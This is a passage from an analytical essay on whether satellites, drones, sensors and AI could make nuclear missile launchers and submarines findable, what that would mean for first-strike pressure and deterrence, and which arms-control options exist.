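MacDonald's *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, later reached a similar conclusion by simulation. It modelled constellations of radar satellites, the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position, and the number of warheads needed to cover the area where the launcher might be. Tracking required at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and cheap or existing countermeasures could defeat it. In a 2023 talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald added that much of the debate rests on a tacit assumption that launcher crews will operate badly, and that with simple changes in how they operate, mobile missiles "can be easily made survivable today".

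The cost estimate may not hold. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study that put the price of building 21 large radar satellites at $33–46 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now makes small ones for $5–10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each scans the ground at about a hundredth of the rate of a satellite in the 2007 study, so about 2,100 would match the full system. At ICEYE's prices, they would cost roughly $10–21 billion, excluding launch and operation. Small radars might not detect slow vehicles as well, even at the same total scanning rate, but a government that wanted thousands of these satellites could plausibly afford them.

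Thousands of satellites would close the gaps in coverage and give launchers fewer blind angles to use, but they would not solve the problem of recognising launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that even the sharpest satellite image could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads. Even a recognition system that mistook only one ordinary vehicle in 10,000 for a launcher could produce about 100 false targets for every real one.

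### Destroying a launcher after finding it

Li was less confident that a launcher would survive once an attacker had located it. An American submarine missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away takes about 14 minutes to arrive. In that time, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can move about 9 kilometres. At the average density of China's roads, it could be anywhere on about 45 kilometres of road, and a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher anywhere along nearly 6 kilometres of road. Destroying the launcher would therefore take eight warheads, or 16 where the roads were dense. For the 20 launchers Li assumed, that meant 160 to 320 warheads, which the United States could easily supply. Moving would therefore not protect the missiles unless they also stayed hidden.

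Fetter and Sankaran give a higher estimate of several dozen warheads for each launcher that can choose among several roads or leave the road. Even on Li's lower figures, attacking a force of 100 launchers would take 800 to 1,600 warheads. Sending the missile new coordinates in flight would require fewer warheads, but the United States has avoided this for its nuclear missiles because an enemy might interfere with the signal.

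Attempts to destroy mobile launchers in conventional wars have had mixed results. In 1991, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for about six weeks, and the US Air Force's post-war survey could not confirm that they had destroyed a single one. In June 2025, Israel controlled the air over much of western Iran and, by its own account, put roughly half of Iran's launchers out of action in 12 days. Iran was still firing missiles on the last day. Hunting launchers has evidently become easier for an attacker that can fly overhead, but a disarming strike has to destroy nearly all of them before they fire.

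### The Cold War at sea

Lieber and Press base their account of how the US Navy trailed Soviet missile submarines partly on research by the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green. From the 1950s, the United States laid networks of microphones on the seabed, and computers on shore picked out the faint sounds of submarines from ocean noise. Aircraft and attack submarines then closed in on the detected submarines. In the late 1960s and 1970s, new attack submarines carried much better sonar and their own computers, and at times the US Navy followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol from the time it left port until it returned.

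The Soviet Union eventually built quieter submarines and gave them longer-range missiles so they could stay in defended waters near home. How well this worked is unclear. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet said that in the mid-1980s the United States could still identify Soviet submarines "by hull number" and knew where each one was. Lieber and Press think the countermeasures greatly reduced the American advantage, but they call that judgement tentative because the documents are still classified.

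This history is weak evidence about how safe American submarines are today. The United States was good at tracking partly because it understood underwater sound better than the Soviet Union did, and the same knowledge helped it make its own submarines quiet. If anything, the Cold War record suggests that the leading navy's submarines are the safest. By contrast, Lieber and Press report that China's submarines were still so noisy in 2017 that experts thought making them survivable would take decades.

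### Are the oceans becoming transparent?

Lieber and Press list several technologies that might make submarines easier to find, including low-frequency sonar, lasers, underwater drones and computer analysis of large amounts of sensor data. In a letter to *International Security*, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that the article offers no valid technical basis for doubting the survivability of American submarines. The criticism has some force, because Lieber and Press calculate how much of North Korea's road network a drone can see but give no detection range or search rate for any of the undersea sensors. They acknowledge that the effect on submarines is too uncertain to predict with confidence, and that a well-run modern submarine in the open ocean is still hard to find, yet they conclude that submarines appear "increasingly vulnerable". A list of promising technologies is not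 enough to support that conclusion.

Fetter and Sankaran did some of the missing calculations, including for radar satellites that would look for the waves a submarine raises at the surface. A fast submarine near the surface makes waves 10 to 20 centimetres high. A satellite might detect these if it concentrated its radar on one small area, but its operators would already need to know where the submarine was. When the radar scans a large area, its resolution is about ten times worse. The waves also shrink quickly as the submarine slows down or goes deeper, and a missile submarine on patrol seldom needs to go fast. At 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres, it makes no detectable waves.

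Another idea is to detect a submarine's magnetic field with quantum sensors, which can measure extremely small changes. The field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive has only ten times the range. Conventional magnetometers can detect a well-demagnetised missile submarine from a few hundred metres. Quantum sensors might detect one from a few kilometres, if they could separate its signal from much larger natural variations in the Earth's field.

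American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. A drone with a detection range of 5 kilometres sweeps a path 10 kilometres wide. At 120 kilometres an hour, it covers 28,800 square kilometres a day, so searching the whole area once a day would take about 10,000 drones in the air at all times. With slower underwater drones, it would take about 100,000.

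These numbers apply to a navy searching the open ocean with no idea where to look. It can avoid that search by waiting outside an enemy's port, as the Americans did, or by placing sensors in a narrow passage such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. Submarines with shorter-range missiles also have less ocean to hide in. Following a quiet submarine after finding it is harder. Fetter and Sankaran think that only a nuclear-powered underwater drone could match its speed and endurance, and that the submarine could release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys to confuse the pursuer.

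### Who gains from countermeasures

Lieber and Press expect targets to develop countermeasures to every one of these methods, but they still expect the searching side to have the advantage. States that try to disarm others are usually richer than their targets, and skill in building sensors also helps in defeating countermeasures. Many countermeasures also create new weaknesses. A launcher that keeps radio silence is harder to locate, but an enemy can more easily cut it off from its commanders. Launchers that avoid coastal roads can evade drones offshore, but this leaves a smaller area to search. Extra guards around a site may reveal that it is important. A state that blocks one kind of sensor still has to deal with all the others.

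The critics' best answer is to the last of these points. The Stanton Foundation proposal argues that at night and under cloud, satellites other than radar satellites contribute very little to tracking. A defender can therefore wait for bad weather, jam or deceive the radar, and move, without having to beat every sensor at once. The proposal argues that this is easier than the Soviet navy's task of quietening its submarines, which was slow and difficult, because jammers and decoys are cheap. Drones and ground sensors can weaken the argument by working under the cloud, but only where the attacker can get them close enough, which is plausible in North Korea and much less so deep inside Russia or China.

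The two sides also disagree about whether mobile launchers are safer in cities. Li's calculations support driving them through built-up areas, where buildings block the radar. Lieber and Press think an enemy can more easily plant sensors and tracking devices unnoticed in cities. Both could be right, and the better choice for a defender would depend on whether satellites or planted devices were the greater threat.

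An attacker would also have to trust a system that it could never fully test. Fetter and Sankaran point out that states may not exercise with all their decoys and disguises in peacetime, so a tracking system that works well for years could fail in the first hours of a war. An attacker can learn from such failures during a long conventional war, but probably not before a disarming strike. Fetter and Sankaran therefore expect that a capable state can keep its launchers hidden, but they are less sure that its leaders will consider concealment enough and not build more weapons too.

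## What AI adds, and the pressure to strike first

Satellites, drones and other sensors already collect more data than analysts can examine, so finding launchers and submarines increasingly depends on software. Press considers gains in computer processing perhaps the most important recent change in sensing, and he expects artificial intelligence (AI) to add to them.

### What AI could change

Most of the relevant AI is machine learning, in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing rules for it. A program trained on images of launchers or recordings of submarines can search for faint traces of them in noisy data. Some of the examples are easy to get. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that China parades many of its launchers through Beijing.

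AI could also learn an enemy's habits, such as its patrol areas, routes and communications, which Press notes the United States studied during the Cold War. Software that predicted a launcher's movements would save warheads as well as time. By Li's figures, it takes eight warheads to destroy a launcher that could be anywhere on 45 kilometres of road. If prediction narrowed that to 5 kilometres, one would be enough. But crews may behave differently in a war than on the patrols the software learned from.

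AI can also combine weak signals. Suppose a sensor reacts to 80 percent of launchers and 5 percent of other vehicles. One reaction then multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 16. Fetter and Sankaran's estimate of false targets implies one launcher per million vehicles. At that ratio, reactions from five independent sensors raise the odds to about even, but only a third of launchers would set off all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Requiring fewer reactions would catch more launchers but also many more false targets. Combining sensors also helps less if one disguise fools several of them.

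Pimpale (2026) makes the boldest claim, which concerns weapons research. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. He thinks this could reverse the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so missile defence is uneconomic. It would become economic if the interceptor cost $100,000.

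That example needs a hundredfold cut in cost, though, because a tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Pimpale's evidence for even a tenfold cut is thin. At two American launch companies, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and components. Pimpale argues that some components, such as the star trackers satellites use to orient themselves, are expensive mainly because of design and testing. A star tracker can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

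### Deception

AI may also help the side hiding its forces. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that militaries could use AI to improve deception enough to offset better sensing. Winter-Levy's co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained Geist's argument in the 80,000 Hours interview.

Fetter and Sankaran describe how this might work against neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition. Researchers have made networks misclassify images by altering the images in ways too small for a person to notice. The altered images often fool other networks too, including ones built independently by different teams. Someone who can't see inside a network can therefore train a substitute, design a deception that fools the substitute, and use it on the original.

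This is less useful to a missile force than it sounds, because the researchers in the experiments could see how the target network labelled their inputs. Chinese engineers cannot send test images to a secret American system and read the results, so they would have to hope that a disguise that fooled their own network also fooled the American one.

Recognition software can also fail without deception. The US Air Force trained an experimental program on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. When testers switched to a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, the program was correct about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent success. Most of the experiments that Fetter and Sankaran cite date from 2021 or earlier, and AI has improved greatly since, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The false confidence is more worrying, because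 a leader deciding whether to attack would have no easy way to check it.

Press replies that even those who doubt AI will help the side searching for nuclear forces concede that owners will be less confident their forces can survive. This is a good reply, but it supports a different conclusion from the one in the 2017 article. If neither side knows whether the disguises work, the attacker has reason to hold back and the owner to take precautions. The nuclear balance may therefore become more dangerous even if a disarming strike becomes no more feasible.

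### Known programmes

The best public account of AI work on finding launchers is still a Reuters report, *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program* (Stewart, 2018). It described several classified American programmes to detect preparations for a missile launch and to track mobile launchers. The Trump administration wanted to more than triple the budget of one of them, to $83 million. A pilot project focused on North Korea, and budget documents showed plans to extend the launcher work to China, Russia, Iran and terrorist groups. One official said the military was already testing an early prototype.

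Some officials thought parts of the system could be usable by the early 2020s. Others were more cautious, including Steven Walker, then head of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, who said humans still had to review the conclusions "because these systems can be fooled".

More is known about related work. Project Maven, begun in 2017, used algorithms to identify targets in drone video from Iraq and Syria. The Global Information Dominance Experiments tested software for detecting early signs of an invasion, such as troops gathering at a border. When Fetter and Sankaran discussed the search for launchers in December 2024, they still relied on the 2018 Reuters report, so little more had probably become public. The United States clearly wants this capability, but outsiders cannot tell how well it works.

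### Could a large AI lead end deterrence?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who also made their case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence. Pimpale thinks a state with a large enough lead could end it. All three agree that an attacker would have to solve several problems at once.

Both sides of the debate expect AI to make mobile launchers easier to find. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that countermeasures such as nets over roads, decoys and faster driving are cheap and need no advanced AI. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale concedes that a defender can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. His answer is to attack in peacetime, while Russian and Chinese launchers are in their garrisons. This relies on the same assumption of surprise that critics challenged in 2006.

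Pimpale proposes finding submarines with radar satellites and with lidar, which uses laser pulses, and following them with underwater drones. He says lidar can reach 200 metres below the surface in clear weather. Winter-Levy replies that a single submarine the attacker missed could carry as many as 200 warheads. Cheaper research could free money for more satellites and drones, but a slow, deep submarine would still not raise waves that radar can detect. Pimpale's case therefore depends on lidar and drones that nobody has shown to work on this scale.

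Pimpale's plan aims to stop the enemy from launching its missiles before the attack lands. The attacker would fire from submarines near the enemy's coast, and its missiles could arrive in under 10 minutes. Enemy leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response, and cyberattacks could delay them further. Pimpale considers this the part of the plan that depends least on AI. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most likely way for AI to matter in disrupting warning and command, but points out that an attacker cannot test them on the real target without risking discovery. Even cutting off a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters that may tell their commanders to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

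Pimpale says missile defence makes the scheme viable, because some weapons will survive any attack. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and he gives each a 55 percent chance of success. By firing four at each warhead, the United States could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all, assuming the interceptors fail independently. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit instead. They would cost $1 trillion at the $10 million each in his example, or $100 billion if the price fell tenfold, not counting launch and replacement. Winter-Levy answers that decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors and that a state could deliver weapons in other ways, such as by nuclear torpedo.

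Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case on most of these points, but their confidence depends on rivals having time to respond. Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need two to five years of building after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, and he puts the current American lead over China at seven months. Unless that lead grew much larger, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished building. Pimpale suggests that the lead might grow, because better AI speeds up AI research.

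Rivals would also see thousands of satellites and interceptors going up, but they might not notice a sudden improvement in software that analyses data the United States already collects. Winter-Levy thinks such an improvement could open a "window of vulnerability" without warning. This danger is more plausible than the one posed by Pimpale's construction programme, and it resembles the hidden American advantage over Soviet submarines.

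### How first-strike pressure works

First-strike pressure does not require a certain victory. Suppose a government in a crisis can either strike first or wait. Striking first costs it L₁, being struck first costs L₂, and waiting costs nothing if peace holds. If the government thinks the chance of being attacked is *p*, the expected cost of waiting is *p* × L₂. Striking first is the cheaper choice when

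*p* > L₁/L₂

Suppose, using invented numbers, that L₂ is 100 and the enemy could retaliate so heavily that L₁, the loss from striking first, is 90. The government should then strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 90 percent likely. If better sensors and missiles cut L₁ to 30, the threshold falls to 30 percent. A government that puts the chance of attack at 40 percent would wait in the first case but strike in the second, even though it thinks an attack is no more likely than before.

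The enemy can make the same calculation. Once it knows that its rival's threshold has fallen, it has more reason to expect an attack and prepare for one. Its preparations then raise the rival's estimate of *p*.

L₁ is also an estimate, so what a government believes about it can matter as much as its true value. Suppose the loss from a first strike is 10 if it works and 90 if it fails. An adviser who thinks the strike has a 90 percent chance of working will put L₁ at 18, which gives a threshold of 18 percent. If the true chance is 25 percent, L₁ is really 70 and the threshold should be 70 percent. An error as large as the one in the Air Force test could therefore lead a government to start a war it would have avoided with better information.

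The targeted state can also misjudge the threat. Fetter and Sankaran describe a government that disables one enemy system in a crisis and then bluffs that it can disable the enemy's nuclear forces next. If the enemy believes the bluff, it may take dangerous precautions against a threat that does not exist.

The model leaves out, among other things, the harm a country suffers by waiting when it is losing a conventional war. If that harm is W when no nuclear attack comes, the threshold becomes (L₁ − W)/(L₂ − W). With L₁ at 30, L₂ at 100 and W at 20, it falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent. This fits the common view that a disarming strike is more likely during a war than in peacetime.

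The model also leaves out every option besides striking or waiting, such as dispersing forces or negotiating. It leaves out moral and political restraint, which helped keep the United States from attacking the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly. And it assumes that leaders calculate carefully. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, point out that people under time pressure rely on mental shortcuts, and that they sometimes trust a machine's conclusions too readily because they assume it is less biased than a person.

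### How threatened states respond

A state that fears for its arsenal can build more weapons, keep them on higher alert or disperse them. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, explains that each option is dangerous. For example, building more weapons can start an arms race, and higher alert makes a false alarm more likely to lead to war.

If only the national leaders can order a launch, an enemy can paralyse a dispersed force by killing them. To prevent this, the leaders have to give more people the ability to fire, which increases the risk of an unauthorised launch. In a crisis, dispersal may also look like preparation for an attack and provoke the enemy to strike first.

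Press thinks command systems may be more vulnerable than the weapons. Even the United States probably has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of targets associated with its missiles, submarines and bombers. American air campaigns usually begin with strikes on radars, communications and leadership. Against a country that uses the same networks for conventional and nuclear forces, an ordinary campaign could look like the start of a disarming strike. The attacker might not intend to give that impression, or even realise that it had.

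Fear may also lead states to take more risks with AI or to attack a rival first. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that the states most worried about their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept risky automation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if governments believe human-level AI will bring decisive military superiority, they have an incentive to wage preventive war to stop a rival from getting it.

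China's build-up is the most important current case. According to Pentagon estimates cited by Pimpale, its arsenal grew from the low 200s in 2020 to 600 warheads in 2025 and could reach 1,000 by 2030. China has also built large warning radars and probably early-warning satellites. A military text describes launching after confirming that enemy missiles are on their way.

This is what Lieber and Press would expect of a state that feared a disarming strike, but it does not prove that fear was the cause. Press links the change to China's growing power and international role. If China intends the new silos to survive a direct attack, they are an odd response to accurate missiles. They make more sense if China plans to launch on warning or wants to use up American warheads.

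### How much survivability is enough?

China's earlier history suggests that deterrence can work without assured retaliation. The Chinese arms control scholar Wu Riqiang found in a 2020 study that China had long been uncertain whether it could retaliate. Pimpale notes that the United States never tried to disarm China, even though some scholars think China had no credible deterrent against it until about 2010.

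The model can explain this. When relations are calm, *p* is close to zero, so a government has no reason to strike even if its threshold is low. China's experience is therefore better evidence about peacetime than about a war over Taiwan. Beijing's decision to build a larger and more secure force suggests that its leaders no longer want to rely on uncertainty, although they may also have other reasons, and China can now afford such a force.

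How much survivability a state needs depends partly on the crises it expects. The mix of mobile and hardened weapons that Press recommends can also reduce the pressure to strike first. An attack on mobile forces may take time, which would alert the state's other nuclear forces. A state with several kinds of weapons can also wait more safely when the signs of an attack are ambiguous.

### Gottemoeller's options

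Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START arms treaty for the United States, predicts in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France will all lose the protection of concealment at about the same time, in 20 to 25 years. There would then be the same pressure to fire their hidden forces before they are destroyed as there is now with missiles in silos.

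Gottemoeller suggests that equal vulnerability might be stabilising. That seems doubtful, because if both sides' weapons are vulnerable, L₁ is low for both, and each has reason to fear that the other will strike first. But she also stresses that targeting a large mobile force in real time would remain extraordinarily difficult, so the vulnerability may never be complete.

Besides decoys and better defences, she proposes three subjects for negotiation:

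- a promise not to target one another's retaliatory forces
- measures to make those forces more predictable, including exchanges of information and secure links between leaders
- limits on certain weapons or technologies

A promise not to target these forces would be hard to verify, because the sensors that find launchers are also used in conventional war. Secure links between leaders are more practical, because they could help correct a false alarm without either side giving up a capability. Treaty limits would do more, but Pimpale objects that the leading state has no incentive to accept a treaty that benefits only the state that is behind. It might have an incentive if it expected to lose its lead, and Gottemoeller thinks America's current advantage in sensing is unlikely to last.
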